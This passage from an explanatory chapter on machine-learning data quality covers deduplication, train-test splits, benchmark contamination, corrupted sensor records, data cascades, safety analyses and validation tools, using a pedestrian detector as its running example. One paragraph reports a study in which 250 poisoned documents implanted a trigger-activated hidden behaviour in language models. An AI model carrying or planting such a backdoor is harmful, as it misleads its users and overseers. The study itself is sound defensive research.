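All the numbers in one band agree with probability *s*ʳ, so the probability of a match in at least one of the *b* bands is

1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

For *s* = 0.8, *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, two documents agree in any given band with probability 0.33. They agree in none of the 20 bands with probability 0.67²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the search finds the pair with probability 0.9996. The program compares only documents that agree in at least one band, which avoids most pairwise comparisons.

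The values of *r* and *b* determine how sharply the search separates similar documents from dissimilar ones. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers per document, with *r* = 20 and *b* = 450 (their paper swaps the two letters).

| Similarity *s* | Match with *r* = 5, *b* = 20 | Match with *r* = 20, *b* = 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.5% |

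The smaller setting produces many false matches, which a slower comparison then has to remove. As a second check, Lee and colleagues counted two documents as duplicates only if their edit similarity, which depends on how many changes turn one text into the other, was above 0.8. Any such limit misses some near-duplicates that fall just short of it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports obvious near-duplicates in the filtered version of C4, with edit distances close to the cut-off.

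Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data for 4.6% of the validation documents in C4 and 14.35% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Both datasets had already been deduplicated by simpler methods. Much of the remaining repetition in C4 was computer-generated text that differed only in names, places or dates, while many near-duplicates in RealNews were the same article on several news sites. When a text appeared in both the training and test data, the researchers deleted the training copy, so the test set stayed unchanged.

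### Splitting by place, time and source

A team can prevent most overlap by assigning each group of related records entirely to the training or test data, instead of assigning records individually. The right grouping depends on what the test is meant to measure.

| Split by | What the team keeps together | What the test estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Place | All images of a street or district | Performance on new streets |
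| Time | All images from one period, with the test period last | Performance on data recorded after training |
| Source | All images of one person or from one camera | Performance on new people or with new cameras |

The SMIRK team split its data by source, keeping each human figure within a single set. Kapoor and Narayanan accept dependence between the training and test sets if the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. A shuttle bus that always drives one route could therefore be trained and tested on images from the same streets, as long as the test images are from later days. The pedestrian detector has to work on streets its makers never visited, so it also needs a split by place.

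The team should also split the data before it copies rare images, fills in missing values or chooses settings, and should use only the training and validation data for those steps. A hash search across the finished split can then find copies that the grouping missed, such as a clip uploaded twice with the wrong location.

When developers split data by group, a test set with thousands of images may contain only a few independent places. MapTRv2 scored between 40.5 and 48.8 on Argoverse 2, depending on which group of cities the mapping team held out. Block cross-validation holds out each group in turn, so developers can see this spread as well as the average. Splitting by region can also leave training and test samples close together at the borders. When the mapping team divided nuScenes by hand into areas with similar mixes of weather, time of day and road type, about 1% of the validation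 and test samples were still within 5 m of a training sample. Kapoor and Narayanan say that keeping training and test data independent is hard in general, because developers often do not know how their records depend on each other. For example, the same pedestrian may walk through two districts on the same day and appear in both the training and test data.

### Benchmark contamination

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are also published. The resulting overlap is called contamination. Developers can look for it by searching the training data for passages from the test. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis that found up to 14.4% of the test examples for various standard tasks word for word in C4. They also report that GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words and flagged up to 90%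 of tasks as potentially contaminated. Such a search can overestimate contamination, since a shared sequence may just be a common quotation. It can also miss paraphrased or translated questions, and outsiders usually can't do this search because they don't have the training data.

Another approach is to test whether a model can recall the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model has to fix the code without seeing the tests that check the fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter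 and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the original repair and up to 15 turns to draw out details. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description, so each had been trained on at least some of the material. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on.

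One weakness of the method is that the questioner has the answer and can reveal parts of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. Another is that a model may have trained on a problem it fails to recall. The published audit also omits the share of contaminated problems and how much contamination raised the scores.

The same audit also found a defect that lowers scores rather than raising them. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of these tests reject correct repairs, while contamination helps a model guess what the tests require. A benchmark score combines the two effects, and nobody can separate them using the score alone. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

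OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, so a benchmark with little contamination can still be invalid. OpenAI also supports privately written tests, which models are less likely to have seen, but outsiders cannot easily check them for errors.

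The car maker would face the same problem if it built its detector on a network that another company had trained on images from the web. It could not search those images for copies of a public test set such as KITTI's. The car maker could instead test on its own unpublished footage, recorded after the other company finished training and on streets that do not appear in its own training set.

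## Corrupted and stale records

New footage the team has kept apart from its training data can still be damaged or out of date. The files usually open normally, so the training program uses them like any others. Some faults alter a single number, while others attach correct numbers to the wrong image.

### Values that pass for ordinary numbers

Many training programs cannot process an empty cell, so developers fill it with a placeholder such as −1 for an unknown age. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) suspect that the choice of placeholder affects the result. A linear model multiplies each value by a weight. If it adds two points to its score for every year of age, replacing an age of 40 with −1 lowers the score by 82 points, and replacing it with −1,000 lowers it by 2,080. A decision tree would usually treat both placeholders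 alike because it only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold.

Some empty cells carry information. In a house-price dataset that Budach and colleagues used, the year the garage was built is missing for houses that have no garage. The team entered 0 for these houses to distinguish them from houses whose year had been lost. Filling every gap with the average year would wrongly indicate that these houses have garages.

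Wrong units also produce valid numbers. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) imitated unit errors by multiplying values by 10, 100 or 1,000. Errors by smaller factors are harder to notice. For example, a pedestrian 15 m away is 49 feet away, and 49 is also a believable distance in metres.

TabPFN is a network that reads a whole table as context and makes predictions without retraining. In experiments on 67 datasets, corrupting between 10% and 40% of the rows also changed the network's internal representations of the undamaged rows, and the change grew with the share of damaged rows. The experiments do not show how many predictions would have changed, because they measured only the representations.

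### Sensors out of step

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and other engineers at Torc Robotics and TÜV Rheinland, lists common faults in data from self-driving vehicles. These faults include mismatched sensor timing, lost messages, and formats that differ between sensors.

Suppose the maker's recording cars carry a lidar as well as a camera, and the team takes each pedestrian's distance from the lidar. A car approaches a standing pedestrian at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the lidar takes its measurement 100 ms before the camera takes its picture. In that time the car travels

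15 m/s × 0.1 s = 1.5 m

so the label places the pedestrian 1.5 m farther away than they are in the image. If all the recordings had this speed and offset, the detector would learn to overestimate distances by 1.5 m. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 m to stop. If it waited until the detector reported that distance, it would reach the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × 1.5) = 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h. With the lidar 100 ms late instead of early, the car would brake too soon. Offsets that varied randomly around zero would partly cancel out in training.

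Lost messages can cause larger offsets. Suppose the camera and lidar each record ten times a second, and the team pairs their data by order in the file instead of by time stamp. Each lost image then shifts every later pair by 100 ms, so three lost images misalign the rest of the drive's data by 300 ms.

A calibration error is a wrong value for a sensor's position, angle or other settings. The table compares these faults using the example of a pedestrian standing straight ahead.

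| Fault | Parked car, pedestrian at 20 m | Car at 15 m/s, pedestrian at 20 m | Car at 15 m/s, pedestrian at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar 100 ms early | 0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Three lost images, pairing by order | 0 m | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Camera angle wrong by 1° | 0.35 m | 0.35 m | 0.87 m |

The timing faults move the label along the direction of travel, and the calibration error in the last row moves it sideways. A team that checked its sensors only on a parked car would find the calibration error but miss both timing faults.

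Schmitt and colleagues recommend time stamps, real-time synchronisation and comparisons between sensors. For lost messages, they suggest storing data temporarily and sending it again. They also point out that manufacturers update sensor software during a project, so a conversion script that suits the early recordings may not suit the later ones.

### Dirty lenses and compressed images

When dirt on a camera lens blurs or hides part of a scene, the effect on training depends on where the labels come from. Annotators who see only the photograph will not draw a box around a person hidden behind a smear. If the boxes come from lidar, the person still gets one, and the detector may learn to treat smears as pedestrians.

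The cars' lenses will also get dirty in use, so dirty images are not necessarily a defect. A team that deleted all of them would create a coverage gap. It would do better to keep a realistic share and check the labels.

Abbaspour and colleagues report that developers compress camera and lidar recordings to save storage. Lossy compression discards detail, often the faint contrasts that people are least likely to notice. A dark coat on an unlit road may differ from its background only by such a contrast, so strong compression could erase the person from the image but leave their bounding box in the labels. Training on compressed images can also create a mismatch if the detector in the car receives uncompressed ones.

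### Deliberate corruption

In data poisoning, someone adds or alters records so that a model trained on them will misbehave. Accidental faults often lower test scores, and the team can usually trace them to a cause such as one recording car or one software version. An attacker can instead aim to make the model misbehave only on particular inputs, which the test set is unlikely to contain.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its training data.

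The model produced gibberish after a certain phrase, which is a harmless behaviour. The result does not establish that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or more complex behaviours, and it provides little evidence about image detectors.

If the finding extends to other kinds of data, a percentage limit on bad records gives little protection. A requirement that 99.9% of a million records be authentic would still allow 1,000 poisoned ones. The team would need to know where each record came from and who could have changed it. Schmitt and colleagues recommend encryption, access controls and audit logs where data enter the company's systems.

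### Records that have gone out of date

An image record goes stale when it describes something outside the picture that has since changed, or when the team changes what a label means. Otherwise, the bounding box in a ten-year-old photograph of a pedestrian is still correct, because the photograph still shows a pedestrian.

An old photograph of a 50 km/h sign is still useful for training a model to read the number, but a table of the speed limit at each location goes out of date as limits change. If towns replace 5% of signs each year with signs showing a different limit, and the table is three years old, then about 14% of its entries (1 − 0.95³) are wrong when training begins.

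Old maps cause a similar problem when a team uses them to label new images. If a town moves a pedestrian crossing between the map survey and the drive that records the images, the label marks a crossing where the image shows bare road.

Changed label rules affect the pedestrian detector most directly. Suppose the annotators leave out people standing on electric scooters, and the team later decides to count them as pedestrians. The dataset has 1,000 scooter riders, and 600 of them have no box because their images were annotated before the change. A detector that learns these frequencies gives a rider a pedestrian score of 0.4, which is below a cut-off of 0.5, so the car does not brake. The team would need more than 200 new labelled examples to raise the score above the cut-off. Relabelling the 600 old ones would remove the conflict, but only if the team recorded which version of the rules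 applied to each image.

Schmitt and colleagues also warn that late or slow requests and collection can lead a team to train on outdated information, and they give the changing seasons as an example. Suppose the car maker asks for drives on wet, leaf-covered roads, but the crews start only in January. The team can train without those scenes, which leaves a coverage gap, or reuse footage from earlier autumns, which may carry labels made under the old rules. To prevent this, Schmitt and colleagues suggest specifying the season, time of day and weather in the collection request.

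### Degrading one quality at a time

Real datasets usually have several defects at once, which makes it hard to tell how much harm each one does. Budach and colleagues therefore damaged one aspect of data quality at a time in nine tables and measured the effect on 15 algorithms, five each for classification, regression (predicting a number) and clustering (grouping similar records). The tables had between 1,000 and 15,157 records and covered subjects such as loans, house prices and contract cancellations by customers. The team increased the damage in steps and ran each setting five times.

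For classification and regression, they damaged the training data, the test data or both. They summarised the effects as follows.

| Quality dimension | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation, such as one spelling per city | Low | Low | Low |
| Completeness | High | High | High |
| Accuracy of the inputs | High | High | High |
| Accuracy of the labels | High | High | Low |
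| Uniqueness (no duplicates) | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Balance between classes | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The low rating for labels in clustering is unsurprising, since clustering algorithms do not use labels.

Even highly rated dimensions often had little effect at first. Classification performance did not fall significantly when less than 40% of the training values were missing. Wrong labels on up to 20% of the training records lowered most algorithms' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by no more than 10%. Regression was more fragile, and its performance fell more than proportionally as completeness or accuracy declined.

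A mismatch between training and test data did more harm. When classifiers were trained on complete data and tested on data with missing values, their scores dropped faster and ended below those of a rule that always chooses the most common class. The drop was smaller when the training data also had missing values. This supports keeping some dirty-lens images in the detector's training set, because its cameras will get dirty.

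When 20% of the labels in the test set were wrong, the measured score was up to about 10% too low. A team could reject a sound model because of this error.

In the later journal version, *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 algorithms and kept the same six dimensions.

### Where cleaning helps

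In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) applied automatic cleaning methods to 14 datasets, most with naturally occurring errors, and trained seven kinds of classifier on the results. They covered missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistencies and wrong labels. For each combination, they used repeated splits and statistical tests to classify the effect of cleaning as positive, negative or insignificant, and corrected for the large number of tests.

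According to Budach and colleagues' summary of that study, repairing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to improve the classifiers, while removing duplicates and inconsistencies tended to have little effect. The evidence on labels is partly artificial because only one of the datasets had real label errors. Li and colleagues added errors to four others by flipping 5% of the labels in some or all classes.

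Cleaning can also damage correct records. One of the outlier rules in *CleanML* flags any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data. If correct values follow a normal distribution, the rule still flags about 0.7% of them. If the detector's maker applied the rule to the average brightness of its images, and only 5% of them showed night scenes, the rule would probably flag most of the night images as errors.

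Hagn and colleagues point out that filling in a missing value risks replacing a gap with an inaccurate value. They also cite a study by Guha and colleagues, which found that automated cleaning was more likely to reduce a model's fairness than to improve it.

A team can also create a mismatch by cleaning the training and test data differently. Nevin (2025) studied this problem for regression in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, cleaning the training and test sets of two datasets independently and training three kinds of model on each cleaned training set. When a car is in operation, its incoming images take the place of the test data, so the maker should be able to apply any repair used before training to those images too.

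Another approach leaves the errors in place and limits how far the model adapts to unreliable input columns. *QuAIL* (2026) describes a training method that does this using the estimated quality of each column. Across 50 datasets, the method performed better on average than ordinary neural networks, and its results were especially robust when data were scarce or the errors were systematic. A team has to know which columns are unreliable before using it.

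### Judging how serious a defect is

Budach and colleagues inserted missing values and wrong labels at random. Most classifiers tolerated 20% wrong labels, but they might not tolerate as many errors that follow a pattern, such as the detector's missing boxes on dark figures. The results therefore cannot be used to set a safe percentage of bad records.

The low rating for duplicates also needs careful interpretation. The team split each dataset before adding copies to the training and test sets separately, so no record was copied from one set into the other. Their results show that exact copies within a set usually do little harm, except in small datasets, but they don't justify ignoring leakage between the two sets.

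The average scores in these experiments can also hide failures on small groups. How much a lower score harms people depends on what the model is used for, since failing to detect a pedestrian can kill someone, while wrongly predicting whether a customer will cancel loses a company some money.

The thresholds are even less reliable for images. The other columns in a table may not reveal a missing value, but neighbouring pixels are often similar, so they can reveal a missing one. If 40% of a photograph's pixels went missing at random, a person could probably still make out a pedestrian, but not if the missing pixels formed one block covering the pedestrian. The harm from a mismatch between training and use seems more likely to carry over to images, because it does not depend on the data being in a table. The tabular results apply most directly to the tables of time, place, speed and distance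 that accompany the images.

The car maker could run a similar experiment on its own images. It would start with a carefully checked set, add one fault at a time at several strengths, retrain the detector for each strength, and report the miss rate separately for day and night. Testing seven faults at five strengths, with three random starting points for each combination, would take 105 training runs. A team with a smaller budget could begin with timing offsets and compression of night images, and damage the records as the real fault would, for example by altering every image from one car.

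## Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who build AI systems to study how one defect leads to another, which an experiment that adds one fault at a time cannot show. They define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues" that create technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later.

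### Interviews with 53 practitioners

The team, all at Google, held the interviews between May and July 2020. The participants worked on systems whose errors can harm people or other living things, for example in cancer diagnosis, lending, road safety and wildlife protection. Twenty-three participants were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries, including ten in Nigeria. The team recruited them through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks and personal contacts, and by asking participants to suggest others.

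Of the 53 practitioners interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers identified four main triggers.

| Trigger | All | India | East and West Africa | US | How teams noticed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% | Poor performance in use | Harm to the people served, complete model failure, abandoned projects |
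| Too little knowledge of the field of application | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% | Poor performance, late talks with experts | Harm to the people served, costly rework |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% | Poor performance, damaged relations with partners | Costly rework, a new data source, leaving the project |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% | Manual checks, mostly by chance | Discarded data, wasted time |

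One kind of data cascade typically began when developers trained a model on clean data and then used it in messy conditions. In one road safety project, the weather could shift the cameras enough for the model to miss traffic violations. These cascades took the longest of any kind to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release.

Developers who lacked knowledge of the field often assumed that their data were reliable. A practitioner in India estimated that insurers had wrongly decided 10–15% of the past claims used as labels, and nobody could correct the errors. A robotics team lost four months of data to poor documentation after collaborators changed the schema, the agreed structure of the records, without understanding the context. By contrast, an aquaculture team saved a large part of its dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break.

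### Rewards for model work

"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" takes its title from a healthcare practitioner in India. Participants in the study said that new models bring publications and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and earn little credit. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data, although 74% of participants had to collect data from scratch. The courses participants had taken mostly used clean, ready-made datasets.

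Data collectors often had no reason to do the work well. One community health worker earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the records, and eventually lost the motivation to complete them. But some field workers paid per task made up records, and high payments sometimes led collectors to over-sample, which skewed the data.

These accounts make it plausible that rewards contribute to cascades. But the study did not compare teams with different rewards, so it cannot show how many cascades better incentives would prevent.

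### Poaching attacks missing from the records

A wildlife team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Most of the attacks were missing from its data, and the developers did not know enough about poaching to notice. Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the problem. As Sambasivan and colleagues point out, such a test measures how well a model fits the data, and a model can fit well even if the data represent the world poorly.

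The team discovered the gap only after deployment, when patrollers disputed the predicted locations. By then, the model's predictions could have led under-resourced patrols to the wrong areas and left others open to poachers. If patrols mainly record attacks in the places they visit, the next dataset would also have contained even fewer attacks from everywhere else, widening the gap.

### What the percentages measure

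The 92% figure is a share of participants, not of projects or models. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, chose only high-stakes fields and asked directly about the later effects of data problems. Their definition of a cascade is also broad enough to include many ordinary data problems that someone found late. But participants could not report cascades they had not yet discovered, so the true rate across the field could be higher or lower. The regional differences rest on very few people, with 12.5% in the US column representing two participants.

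The interviews are better evidence of how cascades unfold. People in unrelated fields described early causes, weak warning signs and late discovery. But they were explaining events in hindsight, and pandemic travel restrictions kept the researchers from watching them work.

*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) describes cascades as largely avoidable. The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, worked closely with experts, documented their data and monitored new records. These habits may not explain the whole difference, since teams with more time and money may find them easier to maintain. The paper also calls for standard measures of the data themselves, because scores such as accuracy describe the model.

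### Later evidence

In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations. Nine of the practitioners worked in automotive and safety-critical AI. Participants described defects that passed through several stages, each of which looked correct. Separate teams were responsible for the data sources, models and checks, but nobody was responsible for the chain between them. This happened even in mature organisations, which qualifies the earlier emphasis on neglected data work. Gopinath and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the fact that a defect is hard to trace once a model has learned it. They recruited participants through professional networks, and one researcher coded the interviews.

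One data cascade began without any neglect. A team studied crashes using data that the vehicles recorded, but the most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware. Even with data from 10,000 crashes, the team could lack the 10% that, by one study participant's account, include 95% of the fatal accidents.

Saeeda and colleagues found that missing feedback was among the most common completeness problems in the car industry's annotation supply chain. Annotators repeated mistakes because nobody reviewed their work in time. A developer quoted in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) accidentally compared models trained on different versions of a dataset. The error was not obvious at first because the model still ran.

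Several data defects together can do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment that combined four kinds of leakage. In 91.8% of the datasets, the combination inflated the test score by less than the sum of the four separate effects, and the median ratio of the combined effect to that sum was 0.03. The paper attributes this to a ceiling set by the strongest kind. A ceiling alone cannot explain a ratio that low if all four effects are positive, because the largest would then be at least a quarter of the sum. The experiment introduced the leaks side by side, whereas in a cascade one defect produces the next.

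### A vague rule for hidden pedestrians

Suppose the car maker tells its annotators to box every pedestrian who is "sufficiently visible" without defining the term. Real datasets have had similar gaps. According to *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), KITTI sorts people into "partly occluded" and "largely occluded" without numerical criteria.

The first batch of images contains 1,000 pedestrians who are more than half hidden, mostly behind parked cars. Annotators interpret the labeling rule differently and draw boxes around 400 of them. A detector that learns this labeling frequency gives such a pedestrian a score of 0.4, below the cut-off of 0.5.

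The maker then uses the detector to suggest boxes for a second batch, which contains another 1,000 such pedestrians. The detector suggests no boxes for them, and the annotators, who have come to trust its suggestions, add only 100. The combined training data now have boxes for 500 of the 2,000 pedestrians, so retraining lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.25.

The test images go through the same process. They show 10,000 pedestrians, including 1,000 who are mostly hidden, of whom 100 have boxes. The detector finds 98% of the other 9,000 and none of the hidden ones:

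- **Measured miss rate:** 280 of 9,100 boxed pedestrians, or 3.1%
- **True miss rate:** 1,180 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 11.8%

If the annotators had recorded how much of each person was visible, the team could see that the detector missed all 100 hidden pedestrians with boxes. Without that information, those misses look like a small part of an acceptable total.

The test could even lead the maker to reject an improved version of the system. Suppose a new version finds 800 of the hidden pedestrians, including 80 of the 100 with boxes. The test counts the other 720 as false alarms, so the team may think the car risks braking for pedestrians who aren't there. *Multiview Detection with Cardboard Human Modeling* (2022) reports the same effect in Wildtrack, a pedestrian dataset with many missing labels. The researchers ignored all predictions in the area where labels were most often missing. That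 made their comparison of methods fairer, but a car maker that did the same would stop testing the cases it needs to check.

Some dataset makers have used rules or checks that could interrupt this chain. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024) describes the OccluRoads dataset, in which a pedestrian counts as fully occluded if less than 25% of the body is visible. A detector first searches each frame, and people then check the frames where it finds nobody. This process could still miss a hidden person if the detector finds someone else in the same frame. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators had to draw boxes around all visible people without automatic suggestions, and a separate team checked the labels.

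### Representing the chain in a safety analysis

An FMEA team would probably list the vague rule, the uncritical use of suggestions and the incomplete test labels in separate rows. When analysts rate one row, they tend to assume that everything else works. For missing training labels, they might enter a severity of 9, an occurrence of 4 and a detection rating of 2, because they expect the test to reveal the problem, which gives an RPN of 72. But the same labels are missing from the test set, so a detection rating of 9 would be more realistic, and the RPN would be 324.

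A fault tree shows the shared cause. Analysts start with an unwanted event and work down to its causes, joining them with AND gates (all the causes are necessary) or OR gates (any one is enough). Here the event is the release of a detector that misses hidden pedestrians, which requires both incomplete training labels and a test that fails to reveal them. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the probability of release is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the vague rule always causes both, the probability is 0.1. A tree cannot contain a loop, though, so the analysts would have to draw each round of pre-labelling separately.

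System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can represent the loop directly. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, the actions used to control it, and the feedback the controller receives. For each action, they ask whether harm could result from omitting it, doing it wrongly or at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon. In the example, the engineers control the annotators through the labelling rule, and the annotators' questions and disagreements should be the feedback. If nobody passes these on, the engineers have no reason to change the rule.

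Most uses of STPA have not covered this stage. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. They proposed an extended version, DeepSTPA, and used it to trace a wrong signal in an emergency braking system back to development decisions, but it took more time and was harder to use than standard STPA. The braking system learned by trial and error in simulation, so the case did not test the method on labelled images. STPA can also cover delays between teams. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used it to identify the risk that developers receive data-filtering requirements too late.

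A team that wants to keep its FMEA can instead number the rows and record how they depend on each other.

| Row | Failure mode | Caused by | Control | The control fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule leaves hidden pedestrians to the annotators' judgement | – | Two people label a trial batch | Both read the rule the same wrong way |
| 2 | Training labels omit hidden pedestrians | Rows 1 and 3 | Test on held-out images | Row 4 occurs |
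| 3 | The detector suggests no boxes for them | Row 2 | Annotators correct the suggestions | Annotators trust the suggestions too much |
| 4 | Test labels omit hidden pedestrians | Rows 1 and 3 | A separate team labels the test images without suggestions | That team uses the same vague rule |

The problems in rows 2 and 3 cause each other, so clarifying the rule would not be enough. The maker would also have to relabel the old images and retrain the detector before using it to suggest boxes again. The maker should relabel the test images first, because until then it cannot measure whether the other repairs have worked.

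## Automated data validation and schema checks

A defect can pass from one step to the next because nobody examines the data in between. Data validation software checks every new batch of records before training starts. The checks use little enough computing to run each time, but they can only enforce rules that an engineer has written or a program has derived from earlier data.

### From statistics to an alert

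A validation system typically works in five steps:

1. The software computes statistics for each column of a batch, such as the share of missing values, the smallest and largest number, and how often each category occurs.
2. Engineers write a schema, or the software infers one from an earlier batch and engineers correct it.
3. The software compares the batch's statistics with the schema.
4. If a statistic breaks a rule, the software raises an alert and may stop the training run.
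5. An engineer works out whether the data or the schema is wrong, and changes one of them.

Suppose the maker of the pedestrian detector keeps a table with one row per image, recording the time, place, light, weather and camera. The schema allows four values for light: "day", "dusk or dawn", "lit night" and "unlit night". After a software update, the recording cars write "night_unlit" instead of "unlit night", and the next batch triggers an alert. The engineers correct the data. If the unexpected value were "tunnel", they might decide the schema was too narrow and add the value to it. Adding a value also stops alerts about it in every later batch, so the change should require a written reason and a second person's approval.

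### TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ

Google and Amazon each published an influential design. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) described the system behind Google's open-source library TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV). Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes of data a day.

A TFDV schema gives each column a type and can restrict its values. Under one rule in the TensorFlow documentation, a column declared as true-or-false but stored as whole numbers is anomalous if it contains a value above 1. The schema can also set separate limits on how much a column's distribution differs between the training data and the data the model receives in use (skew), and between consecutive batches (drift). Skew can result from faulty sampling that captures only part of the data in use, as with the detector's office-hours recordings.

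*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Deequ, an Amazon system that lets engineers write "unit tests" for data, named after the short automatic tests that programmers write for code. An engineer declares constraints, for instance that a column has no missing values or that one time always comes before another. Deequ works out which statistics the constraints need, computes as many as it can in a single pass over the data, and reports the measured value for each constraint that failed. Engineers decide whether a failure counts as a warning or an error. In one example, the number of new records triggers a warning if it is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, and an error if it is more than four.

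Deequ can also test whether columns are still consistent with each other, by training a simple classifier to predict one column from others. For 845,000 fashion products, a classifier predicted the brand from the name alone with an F1 score above 97%. An engineer can set an alert for a drop in the score. The car maker could predict lighting conditions from the hour, date and place, and a drop in the score might reveal a recording car with a faulty clock.

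Schelter and colleagues tested Deequ on a catalogue of 120 million products, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of records. When a dataset grows, Deequ reads only the new records and combines them with stored intermediate results. To update the share of night images, for example, it needs only the stored counts of night images and of all images. This saves no work for a column such as a product number, where every value is different, because the stored result is practically a copy of the column.

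Both designs have had successors. In *TensorFlow Data Validation* (TFDV), Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues (2020) addressed pipelines that run continuously. Google also sells part of TFDV as a database function (Google Cloud, *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*), which compares distributions but does not check a schema. If a column changes type between two batches, a schema check would flag it, but this function omits the column from its report when the user has chosen the Jensen–Shannon divergence. An engineer who sees no alert could conclude that the column is fine.

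### Schemas inferred from data

Writing a rule for every column takes a long time, so Deequ suggests some. If a column has no missing values in a sample, Deequ suggests a rule that it should never have any. If a column has only a few different values, Deequ suggests a rule that future values should come from the same set. Engineers then accept or reject each suggestion.

Schelter and colleagues used Deequ to suggest validation rules from a tenth of a dataset of 5,180 Twitter users, and all but two of the rules held for the rest. One of the two listed ten permitted languages and failed for just under 1% of the remaining users, because the sample had missed rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. This failure also led the team to notice inconsistent spellings such as "en-gb" and "en-GB". The other rule required every user to have posted a different number of messages. A model trained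 on column names from open-source projects gave this rule a 2% chance of being right, so Deequ dropped it. But the model also gave only a 1% chance to the correct rule that screen names are unique.

This test measured whether the rules accept new data of the same kind, not how many errors they catch, so a rule too loose to reject anything would have passed perfectly.

A schema inferred from defective data can also encode the defect as a rule. If the detector's maker derived its schema from the office-hours recordings, the permitted hours might run from 9 to 17 and the only permitted lighting value might be "day". The first recording of a night drive, which the dataset badly needs, would then trigger an alert. Software can infer types and formats from data, but engineers should take ranges and proportions from the dataset specification.

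Researchers are still trying to automate more of this work. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* proposes generating tests for particular kinds of model. A 2025 paper that cites *Unit Testing Data with Deequ* describes a method for learning constraints on the kind of thing a column contains and for finding errors without labelled examples. Some teams may instead ask a language model to write rules from column names or a specification. A useful evaluation of any of these approaches would report how many correct records the rules reject and how many deliberately inserted defects they catch.

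### Distances between distributions

Suppose the specification requires 30% night frames and a new batch has 18%. To decide whether that is close enough, the software needs a measure of distance. For categories, TFDV uses the L-infinity distance, the largest difference in any one category's share:

*L*∞(*P*, *Q*) = maxᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the required share of category *i* and *q*ᵢ is its share in the batch. The night shares differ by |0.30 − 0.18| = 0.12 and the day shares by |0.70 − 0.82| = 0.12, so the distance is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.05, the batch triggers an alert.

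TFDV uses an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence for numeric columns, and users can choose it for categories too. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2:

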